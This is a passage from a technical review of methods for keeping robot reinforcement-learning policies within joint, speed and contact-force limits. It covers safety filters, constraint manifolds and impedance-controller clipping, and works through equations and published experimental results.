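where $\lambda$ sets how sharply the arm reacts and $\zeta\ge1$ makes it more cautious. With $\lambda=20$ per second and $\zeta=1$, an arm moving at 100 mm/s has to begin braking 20 mm before the limit. Its braking peaks at about 370 mm/s², and it approaches the limit without crossing it. If the filter first became active at 3 mm, the same condition would demand 1,700 mm/s², which this arm can't deliver. The quadratic program would then be infeasible, meaning that no action satisfies every constraint.

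To turn a permitted acceleration into motor torques, the filter needs a model of the robot's mass and geometry. It also needs an estimate of outside forces, which it gets by comparing the robot's predicted and actual motion. If the true acceleration can differ from the model by $\delta$, the position can overshoot its limit by about $4\zeta^2\delta/\lambda^2$. With the settings above, an error of 200 mm/s², about 2 per cent of gravity, gives an overshoot of 2 mm. That may be acceptable at a joint limit, but on steel a depth of only 0.063 mm produces 5 N. Raising $\lambda$ to 113 would reduce the overshoot to 0.063 mm, but the arm would have to brake later and harder, at up to about 2,080 mm/s², twice its maximum deceleration.

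Muraccioli and colleagues tested the filter on two robots. On one, a Kinova arm, they ran a policy that had learned without safety constraints and changed the arm's starting posture. Without the filter, the arm exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, but with the filter it stayed within the limit. In normal operation, the filter did not measurably change the motion.

The other robot was a Unitree H1 humanoid, whose walking policy had already been trained for safety. One version of the filter keeps the torques as close as possible to the policy's. Another keeps the accelerations as close as possible to those the policy's torques should cause. The table gives violations per second on the real robot.

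| Limit | Policy alone | Filter, nearest torque | Filter, nearest acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The nearest-torque version reduced violations by 92 per cent, but nearly all of that came from torque, which the filter sets directly. Speed depends on how the real robot responds, and the filter reduced speed violations only slightly or increased them. In simulation, where the model was almost exact, the filter eliminated all violations. The real robot's mass differed from the manufacturer's model by more than 8 kg, an error that the researchers could only partly correct. The force estimate also lags whenever a foot strikes the ground, and they think this lag probably contributed to the speed violations. Contact force also depends on the robot's response, so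 a filter may be similarly unreliable at limiting force on the connector.

On uneven ground in simulation, the program was infeasible in about 5 per cent of cases with the nearest-torque version and 11 per cent with the other. The robot then either damped its motion or went back to the policy's own torques, clipped to the motor limits, and neither response keeps the guarantee. Muraccioli and colleagues didn't use the filter during training, and they warn that introducing it early could restrict exploration too much.

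### Moving only along safe directions

ATACOM changes which actions the policy can choose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) describes the robot's safe configurations as a surface, the constraint manifold, and lets the policy move the robot only along it. In robot air hockey, for example, the mallet has to stay at the height of the table, so the policy can choose any combination of horizontal directions but cannot push the mallet into the table. The policy can therefore explore at random during training. The paper demonstrates this on a real air hockey robot.

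Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, place ATACOM after a large pretrained policy. The executed action has three parts:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=a_{\text{drift}}(s)+a_{\text{err}}(s)+B(s)\,a .$$

The matrix $B(s)$ turns the policy's action into motion along the safe directions. The drift term compensates for motion that would happen without any action, and the error term pulls the robot back if a disturbance pushes it outside the safe set.

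The method needs the robot's current state, a model in which the action affects the motion linearly, and a differentiable formula for every constraint. If the actions are joint velocities, the model only has to describe the arm's geometry, which the robot's software normally contains. The layer runs at 60 Hz and the policy at 15 Hz, so the layer updates its correction as the robot's state changes between policy outputs. Xu and colleagues' system executes ten actions between observations, so it would also need a filter that keeps running throughout the sequence.

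Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a pretrained VLA, on 300 demonstrations of a Franka arm putting objects into a box. Without the safety layer, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With it, every successful attempt was safe. The success rate was similar on average with and without the layer. It rose on the easiest task, where avoiding the table gave the gripper a better hold, and fell somewhat on the hardest. The average time per successful attempt rose from 23 to 25 seconds.

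They also trained Octo, another pretrained policy, on 500 air hockey demonstrations that respected all the limits. The unfiltered policy still broke the limits at every stage of training, while the filtered one stayed within them and scored about as often. In an earlier paper, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (Tölle, Gruner and colleagues, 2025), the unfiltered policy's violations grew as imitation training continued. The papers give conflicting accounts of whether these tests ran on the physical robot or in simulation, which makes the trend hard to interpret. Both show that a policy trained to imitate safe demonstrations can still be unsafe.

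### A policy that pushes back

*POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) instead builds the protection into the policy network, so no separate filter has to run. The engineer marks out a buffer zone just inside the limit, and training forces the network to be affine there, meaning its output is a linear function of the state plus a constant. Over a box-shaped zone, an affine function takes its largest and smallest values at the corners. If the robot's response is also affine and the policy moves the robot away from the limit at every corner, it does so everywhere in the zone, and the robot can't cross the buffer.

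Real responses aren't exactly affine, but the argument still holds if the deviation is small. If the rate at which the robot approaches the limit never differs from an affine formula by more than $\epsilon$, the robot only needs to retreat at a rate of at least $2\epsilon$ at each corner. An engineer can estimate this deviation from measurements, without equations for the robot. Bouvier and colleagues assume that the robot responds to the same action the same way every time, and that the action directly controls the rate of change of the limited quantity. In simulations of a pendulum and a seven-joint arm, they report that their method satisfied constraints better and earned higher reward than competing methods.

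The guarantee holds only after training has converged. Before then, the policy may be affine in the buffer and still push the system towards the limit, so the method doesn't enforce a hard limit during online fine-tuning. Exploration noise would also invalidate the calculation.

The buffer would have to be very thin for a force cap. On steel, the force rises from 3 to 5 N over 0.025 mm. An arm moving at 5 mm/s covers 0.1 mm in each step at 50 Hz, so it could cross the entire buffer between two decisions.

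### Filters for policies that work from camera images

AEGIS, the safety layer in *VLSA*, obtains the distances that a barrier needs but a VLA's image inputs don't directly provide. A vision-language model uses the instruction to identify the object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras provide its shape. AEGIS then encloses the obstacle and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and applies a barrier to the distance between them. Solving the resulting quadratic program takes 0.36 milliseconds.

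The tests used 1,600 simulated episodes based on the LIBERO tasks, with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. The base policy was $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$.

| Actions controlled | Policy | Episodes without a collision | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Position only | $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 17.1% | 57.8% |
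| Position and rotation | $\pi_{0.5}$ with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |

Safety and success improved together, since a robot that knocks an obstacle over often blocks its own path to the target. But the robot still collided in 22 to 31 per cent of episodes. The paper proves that the gripper can't touch the obstacle if the layer identifies the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the gripper and the obstacle. In practice, the layer sometimes picked the wrong object, misplaced it or underestimated its size. It also left the rest of the arm unprotected.

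The filter could also push the robot into positions that were rare in its training data, such as unusually high above the table, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to finish the task. On the longest tasks with rotation, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. Fine-tuning with the filter in place could help, because the policy would then practise in the states the filter leads it to.

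Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) address dead ends in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. Their ideal rule multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the same policy will then finish the task safely. Suppose a policy gives one action a probability of 0.7, with a 0.1 chance of finishing safely afterwards, and another a probability of 0.3, with a 0.6 chance. The products are 0.07 and 0.18, so the second action is better, even though the policy originally gave it a lower probability.

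A robot can't calculate these chances exactly, so the practical method, VICS-G, scores a few candidate actions using signs such as recent failed attempts. It reconsiders an action mainly when the action repeats a move that failed or was linked to a collision, so the robot can still enter a dead end for the first time. Nguyen and colleagues compared VICS-G with the policy alone and with a decoder that judges only the safety of the next action. The table shows success rates and average safety costs for simulated household robots without safety training.

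| Task | Policy alone | Next action only | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89.4%, 1.7 | 77.5%, 0.9 | 89.4%, 1.6 |
| Find an object | 78.0%, 8.0 | 67.5%, 0.9 | 75.5%, 3.4 |
| Find and pick up | 48.8%, 15.1 | 30.8%, 3.0 | 51.2%, 10.8 |

Across these tasks and the same tasks with safety-trained policies, VICS-G reduced cost by between 1.9 and 57.5 per cent, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy alone. It helps a policy complete tasks more safely, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within a limit. Judging only the next action gave much lower costs, partly because it ended many attempts early. An engineer enforcing a force cap might prefer this method, since an abandoned insertion wastes only a few seconds.

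Looking further ahead helped a little. When the decoder simulated four possible futures for each of up to three actions at one early decision, the safety-trained policy succeeded without any cost in 30.2 per cent of fetching attempts, up from 27.9 per cent.

### Why force is harder than distance

Most of these filters keep the robot away from objects, but a plug has to touch its socket. A filter can allow this by placing the "wall" slightly behind the surface, at the depth where the force reaches 5 N. That depth depends on stiffness, so the filter needs both the material and the exact position of the surface as inputs. If the position is wrong by 0.1 mm, the force on steel can be wrong by 8 N.

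The filter could use measured force instead, with the barrier $h=F_{\max}-F$. During contact, the spring model gives $\dot F=K_e v$, where $K_e$ is the stiffness of the surface, and the condition becomes

$$v\le\frac{\alpha\,(F_{\max}-F)}{K_e}.$$

Before contact, the force is zero and doesn't depend on speed. The barrier condition therefore allows any speed until the plug touches, when the limit suddenly drops. With $\alpha=5$ per second and a cap of 5 N, the highest permitted speeds at first touch are:

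| Surface | Highest speed at first touch |
|---|---|
| Foam | 8.3 mm/s |
| Hard paper | 1.25 mm/s |
| Aluminium | 0.42 mm/s |
| Steel | 0.31 mm/s |

An arm that arrives at 5 mm/s is already moving too fast for every surface except foam. The filter would command it to slow down, but the arm responds with a delay, so the force on steel would reach about 14 N first, as calculated earlier.

Unknown stiffness makes this worse. If the filter assumes foam and the plug meets steel, it lets the arm move at 8.3 mm/s at first touch. In one 20-millisecond step, the arm moves 0.17 mm deeper, which adds 13 N. It is safer to assume steel, but if the surface is foam, the force takes more than five seconds to get two-thirds of the way to the cap, which may be too slow for a connector that needs a firm push.

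A workable design would assume the stiffest material the robot might touch and slow the arm wherever contact is possible. On steel, the arm's delay alone limits the contact speed to the 1.7 mm/s calculated earlier, and a filter running at 50 Hz can add another 20 milliseconds of delay, which lowers the limit to 1.1 mm/s. If the socket's position is uncertain by 2 mm, the arm needs about 1.8 seconds to cover that distance at the lower speed. These figures assume an accurate force sensor with no delay.

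There may also be no safe action for the filter to choose. If the plug is wedged at an angle, for example, pushing, retreating and turning may all raise the force on some part of it. The filter therefore has to keep the robot from reaching that state. Limits inside the motor controller, which the next section covers, act on force more directly.

### Which action should the policy learn from?

When a filter changes an action, the training data can contain either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot executed. If the policy proposes 20 mm/s and the robot executes 10 mm/s, recording 20 treats the filter as part of the robot, while recording 10 correctly describes what caused the result.

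Pham and colleagues compared the options in 7,000 simulated episodes of an industrial arm reaching for a target near an obstacle.

| Training method | Collisions | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | Continued throughout | 5,350 |
| Filter, learn from proposed actions | None | 4,950 |
| Filter, learn from executed actions | None | Not reached |
| Filter, learn from both | None | 3,250 |

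Learning from executed actions failed because the training algorithm, TRPO, requires data from the policy's own action distribution. If the policy outputs speeds around 20 mm/s with a standard deviation of 2 mm/s, 10 mm/s is five standard deviations away, so the policy would almost never produce it. Pham and colleagues also believe the corrected actions were too far from the policy's own. Methods that train a critic on data from any source don't need this match, so they can store the executed action.

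Learning from proposed actions alone has a different weakness. If the limit is 10 mm/s, proposals of 20 and 200 mm/s produce the same motion and the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the larger one and the policy can come to rely on the filter. The policy may then run constantly at the limit, where any error in the model matters most, and would be dangerous without the filter. The method that learned from both proposed and executed actions avoids this by penalizing each proposal that breaks a constraint, then training again on the executed action with the full reward. It learned the fastest of the four methods, so a filter can speed up learning as well as protect the robot.

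### A free learner with a guardian

*Guardian* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate components for learning and for enforcing the limit. Its method, RLPD-GX, combines recorded data with online practice. A learner proposes the action with the highest predicted reward, and a guardian replaces it with the nearest permitted action. The training data store the executed action, not the proposed one.

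The critic also has to take the guardian into account. Otherwise it might value a state highly because of a hard push that the guardian would never allow. Its estimates therefore use only permitted actions in the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\max_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Cai and colleagues prove that this update is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 1, they differ by at most $\gamma$ after one update, so repeated updates converge from any starting estimates to the value of the best policy that uses only permitted actions. The proof assumes exact calculations for every state and action, which a neural network only approximates. It also requires at least one permitted action in every state that the agent reaches, so the rule that defines permitted actions has to exclude dead ends.

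The practical algorithm differs from this formula in ways that could matter for a robot. The guardian replaces a forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted action, but the critic's target removes forbidden actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If 30 per cent of proposals are too fast, the robot will move at exactly the speed limit 30 per cent of the time, while the critic's target is calculated as if those moves were spread over lower speeds. The learner is also updated using the critic's estimates for its raw proposals, including forbidden ones, which never appear in the online data. The critic may overestimate the value of these forbidden actions, so the learner could keep proposing them even though the guardian prevents their execution. Using the lowest estimate from several critics reduces this risk.

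The main test was Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games with 100,000 steps of practice each. RLPD-GX achieved an average normalised score of 3.02, which Cai and colleagues report is 45 per cent better than earlier methods that mix recorded and online data. They also report stronger safety and higher returns than established safe-learning methods. The score reflects the whole system, including new schedules for selecting training data, so it doesn't measure the benefit of the guardian alone. Video games also suit a guardian much better than a connector does, because explicit rules can define the forbidden actions. Cai, Zhang and Wang (2026) present the same method and Atari score under a new title, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*.

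### Does the filter make the final policy worse?

In principle, a filter can enforce the limit without reducing the best performance possible within it. Suppose the filter blocks an action only when no safe continuation would remain. A policy that never breaks the limit never takes such an action, so the filter doesn't change it. The best safe policy is therefore still available, and no filtered policy can do better, because every filtered policy is safe.

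Practical filters are stricter than safety requires. A barrier with $\alpha=5$ makes an arm take at least 0.9 seconds to close a gap from 2 mm to 0.02 mm, even if it could brake safely from a higher speed. This is a drawback when fine-tuning is meant to speed up insertion. Doubling $\alpha$ halves the time but leaves less room for errors and delay. Learning can also stop short of the best safe policy. If almost every action the policy proposes in some state is too fast, the robot keeps executing the same corrected action and collects little information about gentler ones.

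### What a closeness penalty still adds

With a reliable filter, the closeness penalty no longer has to protect the hardware, so an engineer can choose its weight purely for good learning, without guessing how much reward the robot could gain by breaking the cap. The penalty still keeps early exploration near behaviour that works. It also discourages extreme proposals where the reward is flat, because 200 mm/s is much further than 20 mm/s from what the pretrained policy would do.

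The KL penalty should compare the two policies' proposals, or their actions after both pass through the same filter. A filter moves many proposals to the same permitted action, so the executed speed can have a positive probability of being exactly 10 mm/s. An unfiltered Gaussian gives any exact speed a probability of zero, so the KL divergence of the executed actions from it would then be infinite. Using the same filter for both policies avoids this problem and can't increase the divergence between them, by the data-processing inequality.

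A pretrained policy that proposes actions over the limit can keep the fine-tuned policy from learning to stay within it. Suppose the pretrained policy proposes 20 mm/s where the limit is 10, and training penalises both the squared distance from that proposal and the squared size of the filter's correction. With equal weights, and nothing else affecting the choice, the total penalty is lowest when the fine-tuned policy proposes 15 mm/s, so the filter would have to correct it every time, however long it trained. In a system such as that of Xu and colleagues, which penalises distance from the VLA's proposed action, the engineer can filter the VLA's proposal before measuring the distance. Both penalties are then zero at 10 mm/s.

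## How can the motor controller itself cap contact force?

A filter that corrects speeds or positions needs a value for the surface's stiffness to limit force. The motor controller underneath the policy can limit the arm's force more directly, because on many research robots it calculates a force at every step. It also reacts much faster than the policy.

Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SERL*, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, describe the usual two layers. The policy sets a new target position for the gripper 10 times a second. An impedance controller then works out the motor torques 1,000 times a second, so it takes 100 steps for every decision the policy makes. Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper pulling towards the target:

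$$F=k_p\,e+k_d\,\dot e+F_{\mathrm{ff}}+F_{\mathrm{cor}} .$$

Here $e$ is the distance from the arm to its target, $k_p$ is the spring's stiffness and $k_d$ is the damper's strength. $F_{\mathrm{ff}}$ is any extra force the engineer adds in advance (feed-forward), and $F_{\mathrm{cor}}$ compensates for Coriolis forces, which arise when several joints move at once.

A spring is gentler than a stiff position controller, but it doesn't cap the force. With a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a target 30 mm behind a hard surface produces a push of 30 N. Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, warn that a policy that outputs target poses can cause unbounded forces if a target leads to a collision. A softer spring would push less but make the arm less accurate. At 167 N/m, the same target produces 5 N, but 2 N of joint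 friction could hold the gripper 12 mm from its target.

### Clipping the distance to the target

Luo and colleagues keep the spring stiff and limit how far it can stretch. At every control step, the controller keeps the target within a distance $\Delta$ of the arm's current position. If the policy outputs a target 30 mm ahead and $\Delta$ is 5 mm, the spring pulls towards a point 5 mm ahead. The spring force therefore never exceeds $k_p\Delta$, which is 5 N in this example, whatever target the policy outputs.

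The damper depends on how fast $e$ changes. In the worst case, $e$ goes from $-\Delta$ to $+\Delta$ in a single control step. A step lasts $1/f$ seconds, where $f$ is the control frequency, so the rate of change is at most $2\Delta f$ and

$$|k_p\,e+k_d\,\dot e|\;\le\;k_p\Delta+2k_d\,\Delta f .$$

With $k_d=20$ N s/m and $f=1{,}000$ Hz, the damper's term is 200 N and the full bound is 205 N, 41 times the force cap. The bound increases as the controller gets faster, because the same jump then takes less time.

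The damper reaches 200 N only if the target jumps from one side of the arm to the other within a millisecond. While the arm presses steadily against a surface, $e$ is constant and the damper adds no force. The SERL system also smooths the policy's targets before the controller uses them, which makes such jumps unlikely.

An engineer could tighten the guarantee by limiting the target's speed. If the target moves at no more than 0.1 m/s and the arm is at rest against the socket, the damper adds at most 2 N. The damper could instead use only the arm's measured velocity, as in the controller that Brown and colleagues use. A new target then causes no jolt, because the damper only resists the arm's own motion. Shrinking $\Delta$ until the full bound equals 5 N is less practical, because $\Delta$ would have to be 0.12 mm. The steady push would then be only 0.12 N, probably too little to overcome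 friction.

### Why the arm can still move fast

The engineer could instead clip the policy's actions, but that would make learning very slow. Luo and colleagues point out that a circuit board may tolerate so little force that $\Delta$ has to be limited to micrometres. Even with a limit of 0.1 mm per action, a policy that acts 10 times a second could move the arm at only 1 mm/s. A 100 mm approach would take 100 seconds and 1,000 decisions.

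Inside the fast loop, the same limit is much less restrictive. As the arm moves, the clipped target moves ahead of it, by up to 0.1 mm at each of the 100 control steps. That allows up to 10 mm per decision if the arm keeps up. In general, clipping doesn't slow free motion as long as

$$M\,\Delta\ge|a|_{\max},$$

where $M$ is the number of control steps per decision and $|a|_{\max}$ the largest movement the policy can request. When the arm meets a surface it stops, and the clipped target stops too. The controller therefore needs no force sensor to be fast in the air and gentle in contact.

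Luo and colleagues checked this by commanding an arm to move into a table and then through open space. The controller clipped the target during the first movement but not the second. The logs record positions, so they confirm the clipping but don't give the contact force in newtons. They prefer this method to force sensing because force sensors can be noisy and hard to calibrate, and because a force threshold doesn't specify how the robot should move once it is reached.

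In *SERL Franka Controllers*, the accompanying software for Franka arms, Luo and Xu present clipping as a way to combine compliance with accuracy. A 5,000 N/m spring with a 1 mm clip and a 1,000 N/m spring with a 5 mm clip both limit force to 5 N, but friction displaces the stiffer spring only a fifth as far.

### Learning on top of this controller

The policies in *SERL* each started from 20 demonstrations and then practised on a real Franka arm.

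| Task | Training time | Success in 100 trials | Advantage over imitation from 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a connector into a circuit board | 20 minutes | 100% | 10 times the success rate |
| Route a cable into a clip | 31 minutes | 100% | 5 times |
| Move an object between bins and back | 105 minutes for two policies | 100% | 1.7 times |

Researchers at the University of Washington also used the package to train a peg-insertion policy on their own robot. Training took 19 minutes, and the policy then succeeded in all 100 trials.

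None of these policies had a closeness penalty. Demonstrations supplied half of each training batch, but the objective did not penalize the policy for departing from them. A robot can evidently learn a delicate insertion on real hardware without staying near a pretrained policy. Luo and colleagues call the clipping crucial for contact-rich tasks, which is plausible, but they report success rates and times, not forces or counts of damaged parts.

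The same controller would suit a large pretrained policy. Xu and colleagues' system receives an observation every fifth of a second, and a controller running at 1,000 Hz would clip the target 200 times in that interval.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only the force from the controller's spring and damper terms, so the total force on the socket can exceed it. Robots also add feed-forward torques to support their own weight. If the software underestimates the gripper's mass by half a kilogram, the arm presses down with an extra 4.9 N, which is almost the entire cap. Similarly, if a person leans on the arm with 20 N while the plug rests in the socket, the controller's contribution stays within its limit, but the socket bears most of the extra load.

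The most serious omission is the arm's momentum. Suppose the moving parts of the arm act like a mass $m$ of 3 kg that hits a surface of stiffness $k=50{,}000$ N/m at a speed $v$ of 0.25 m/s. The surface compresses until it has absorbed all the kinetic energy, so $\tfrac12mv^2=\tfrac12kx^2$, and the peak force is

$$F_{\mathrm{peak}}=kx=v\sqrt{mk}=0.25\times\sqrt{3\times50{,}000}\approx 97\text{ N}.$$

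The surface compresses by 1.9 mm. The force passes 5 N after 0.4 milliseconds, before the controller's next step, and peaks after 12 milliseconds.

A clipped spring can produce such an impact. A constant force of 5 N accelerates 3 kg to 0.25 m/s over just 19 mm. The damper in *SERL* doesn't prevent this, because it acts on changes in $e$, and $e$ stays constant while the clipped target moves ahead of the arm.

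Clipping also limits how hard the spring can brake. If the spring keeps pushing forwards with 5 N after first touch, the peak force rises to 102 N. Even if it reverses at once and pulls back with 5 N, the peak is still 92 N, so a force cap also needs a speed cap.

How low the speed cap has to be depends on the controller's push, $P$. Adding the work done by that push to the energy balance gives

$$F_{\mathrm{peak}}=P+\sqrt{P^2+mkv^2}.$$

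Even at almost zero speed, the peak force is $2P$, because a suddenly applied force carries the arm past its resting point. Damping reduces this peak, but a damper of 20 N s/m makes little difference on a stiff surface. A controller allowed to push with 5 N at first touch could therefore reach nearly 10 N. The engineer could limit the push to 2 N during the approach and raise it slowly once the plug is in contact. The table uses the surface stiffnesses from Pham and Pham and a moving mass of 3 kg.

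| Surface | Peak force at 0.25 m/s, from momentum alone | Highest contact speed for a 5 N cap, with a 2 N push |
|---|---|---|
| Foam | 24 N | 24 mm/s |
| Hard paper | 61 N | 9.1 mm/s |
| Aluminium | 106 N | 5.3 mm/s |
| Steel | 122 N | 4.6 mm/s |

A softer mount for the socket would allow a higher speed. Considering momentum alone, the speed limit for a 5 N cap is 13 mm/s on the 50,000 N/m surface. If the socket sits on a 1,000 N/m spring, the limit rises to about 90 mm/s, ignoring the socket's own mass. This protection is mechanical, so it works without any sensor or software.

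In their survey, Zhang and colleagues recommend that a limit on force also cover its rate of change and its impulse, which is the force added up over time. They also explain that contact is hard to certify because the equations of motion change abruptly between free movement, impact, sticking and sliding. A proof that works for one of these can therefore fail at the transition to the next.

### A limit that tightens on contact

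The controller in *SHaRe-RL* limits force to 30 N while the arm moves freely and lowers the limit when it measures contact, whereas a fixed clip applies the same limit in both cases. The policy acts at 10 Hz. A 500 Hz loop converts its actions into forces, limits the force on each axis separately and sends the result to the robot's own force controller.

If the measured force is $F_t$, the next limit is

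$$F_{\mathrm{lim}}=\alpha(F_t)\,F_{\max},\qquad \alpha(F)=\alpha_{\min}+(1-\alpha_{\min})\,e^{-F/\theta},$$

where $F_{\max}$ is the 30 N limit for free motion. With no contact, $\alpha$ is 1. As the force rises, $\alpha$ falls towards its minimum, $\alpha_{\min}$, at a rate set by $\theta$.

The analysis assumes rigid contact, so that the force measured at the next step equals the force commanded at this one. If the policy keeps asking for more than the limit allows, the force follows the recurrence $F_{t+1}=\alpha(F_t)F_{\max}$. The engineer chooses $\theta$ so that 5 N is a fixed point, a force that reproduces itself. The force settles there from nearby values if the limit doesn't overreact, which requires

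$$|\alpha'(5)|\,F_{\max}<1 .$$

If $\alpha_{\min}$ were zero, the left side would be 1.8, and small errors would grow with each step. With $\alpha_{\min}=0.12$, it is 0.82. If the policy then commands 20 N, the force goes from 20 to 3.6, 6.8, 4.1, 6.0 and 4.4 N as it converges on the 5 N target. With $\alpha_{\min}=0.16$, the force drops from 20 to 4.8 N and stays within 0.05 N of the target from the next step on.

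Even in this ideal model, the first force is 20 N, because the limit tightens only after the sensor detects contact. *SHaRe-RL* says the mechanism "provably bounds interaction forces", but the proof is about where the force settles. The rigid-contact assumption also leaves out the arm's mass and response delay. In the collision test described in the first section, settling took 0.3 seconds on average, or about 150 steps of the 500 Hz loop. After that, the force differed from its target by an average of 0.004 N, with a standard deviation of 0.37 N. A force that varies around 5 N exceeds 5 N about half the time, so a designer would need a lower target, such as 3.5 N, to stay below the cap even in steady contact.

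When each axis has its own limit, the total force on the part can also exceed that limit. With 5 N along each of three axes, the total is 8.7 N. *SHaRe-RL* reports no trouble from this, since contact in its task acts mainly along one direction. Torque is a greater concern. The limit during contact is 0.5 N m, which allows 50 N at each point if a wedged plug touches the socket at two opposite points 10 mm apart. These two forces cancel in the total, so the force limits don't detect them.

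The learning results are strong but come from only two training runs. After three hours of practice with an industrial connector, the robot succeeded in all 20 test attempts and took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with 4.5 seconds for a skilled person steering the arm. HIL-SERL, a successor to SERL that lets a person correct the robot during training, reached 65 per cent success and took 7.4 seconds.

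Much of that gap probably comes from the task structure rather than the force limit. In *SHaRe-RL*, scripts handle the approach and the push along the insertion axis. The policy learns only to move sideways and rotate the plug, so it can't choose to push harder. When a person steered the robot, the adaptive limit gave 100 per cent success in 4.5 seconds and a fixed clip gave 90 per cent in 5.2 seconds. The adaptive limit therefore makes the task somewhat easier, mainly by allowing faster movement before contact.

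### Letting the policy choose stiffness or force

Variable impedance control lets the policy adjust the arm's stiffness during a task. In He and Deng's method, the policy outputs a gain, which sets how strongly the arm responds to a position error. The controller restricts this gain to an allowed range and limits how quickly it can change. The gain therefore stays within that range at every step, both during and after training. But the force also depends on the position error, so if the peg gets stuck while its target keeps advancing, the force rises even at a constant gain.

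He and Deng tested the policy in simulation, with a peg entering a hole tilted by about 17 degrees and force limits between 6.5 and 9 N. The policy had an overall success rate of 85.8 per cent, compared with 50.1 per cent for a controller that always used the middle of the gain range. The policy moves more slowly when the limit is low, but at 6.5 N, the strictest limit in training, it met the limit in only 36.9 per cent of attempts. A version that never received the limit as an input did so in 3.1 per cent.

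At 5.5 N the figure fell to zero, although most attempts still completed the insertion. Some of this may be unavoidable, since no policy can seat a plug that needs 8 N while a controller caps its push at 5 N. The policy also depended heavily on the kind of contact it was trained on. Compliance rose to 94.8 per cent when the contact was 25 per cent softer and fell to 32.5 per cent when it was 25 per cent stiffer. When He and Deng combined stiffer contact with more friction, larger position errors and sensor noise, every method they tested scored zero.

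A policy can also command force directly. Brown and colleagues use hybrid control, in which the policy chooses whether the controller should follow a position or a force in each direction. The policy can press the peg down with a chosen force while it searches sideways for the hole. Force control is risky in open space because the arm keeps accelerating when it has nothing to push against. Training therefore rewards the policy for choosing force control when the peg is touching something in the simulator, and position control otherwise. The full method, MATCH, also restricts each learning update to the command that the controller used.

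In simulation, a peg broke when the force exceeded 10 N. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 100 test episodes each.

| Control method | Success | Broken pegs | Average force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 95.4% | 1.6% | 1.9 N |
| Variable impedance | 95.2% | 1.4% | 2.0 N |
| Hybrid, basic training | 98.2% | 0.4% | 3.0 N |
| Hybrid, MATCH | 97.0% | 0.0% | 2.7 N |

The hybrid policies pressed harder on average but broke fewer pegs. Brown and colleagues suggest that steady pressure keeps the peg in contact during the search, whereas the position policies repeatedly lost contact and struck the surface again. A low average force is therefore weak evidence that a robot stays under a force cap. Zero breaks in 500 episodes is encouraging but consistent with a true break rate of up to 0.6 per cent.

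Policies trained in simulation performed more than 1,600 insertions on a real Franka arm. When the estimate of the hole's position was least accurate, MATCH succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts and position control in 33 per cent. MATCH applied up to 30 per cent less force on average than variable impedance control. The only insertion to exceed the 20 N breaking threshold used position control. These results are good evidence for hybrid control, but the policy chooses the force target and the arm can overshoot it, so the method doesn't enforce a cap by itself.

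### Limiting energy instead of force

Impact force depends on speed, so a controller can also limit it by capping the arm's kinetic energy. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) do this in *ContactRL* for a robot that picks small objects from a person's palm. They first train a policy in simulation with a reward for gentle contact and a penalty for forces above 50 N. Without the force term, the policy exceeded 50 N in 52 per cent of simulated episodes. Adding it reduced this to 13 per cent, and further terms for smooth movement and a slower final approach reduced it to 0.2 per cent.

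The comparison methods use cost budgets. All three policies ran for 1,000 simulated episodes, and forces are means with standard deviations.

| Method | Success | Contact force | Rate of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 ± 14.7 N | 0.20% |
| CPO | 33.3% | 6.1 ± 44.0 N | 2.41% |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 55.6% | 14.8 ± 29.6 N | 0.20% |

ContactRL was much more successful at the task than the multiplier method, but the paper's table lists one violation for each, which is too few to rank them on safety. CPO had the lowest average force but the most violations, so its average again did not reflect a few very hard contacts.

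On the real robot, Mulkana and colleagues add a shield based on a control barrier function. It keeps kinetic energy, $\tfrac12mv^2$, below 0.30 joules by scaling down commands that are too fast. They put the moving mass at 0.93 kg, which makes the speed limit 0.8 m/s. The shield wasn't active while the policy learned, but adding it doesn't require retraining the policy, so an engineer could use the same limit during online fine-tuning.

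The peak force that the energy cap allows depends on the stiffness of whatever the robot touches. An impact with energy $E$ on a surface of stiffness $k$ has a peak force of $\sqrt{2Ek}$, so a cap of 0.30 joules keeps the force below 50 N, as Mulkana and colleagues say it does, only if the stiffness is under about 4,200 N/m. On the 50,000 N/m surface in the earlier example, the same energy produces 173 N. To keep an impact there below 5 N, the energy cap would have to be 0.00025 joules, which is 1,200 times smaller.

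In 360 handovers with twelve volunteers, the measured force always stayed below 10 N, and it stayed below 7 N in 95 per cent of trials. Having no violations in 360 independent trials is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.8 per cent. In a separate test, only half of the robot's movements ended within 1 cm of the goal. Some volunteers moved their hands slightly to help the robot complete the pickup, whereas a rigid socket can't yield or adjust.

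### Proof, measurement and safety-rated hardware

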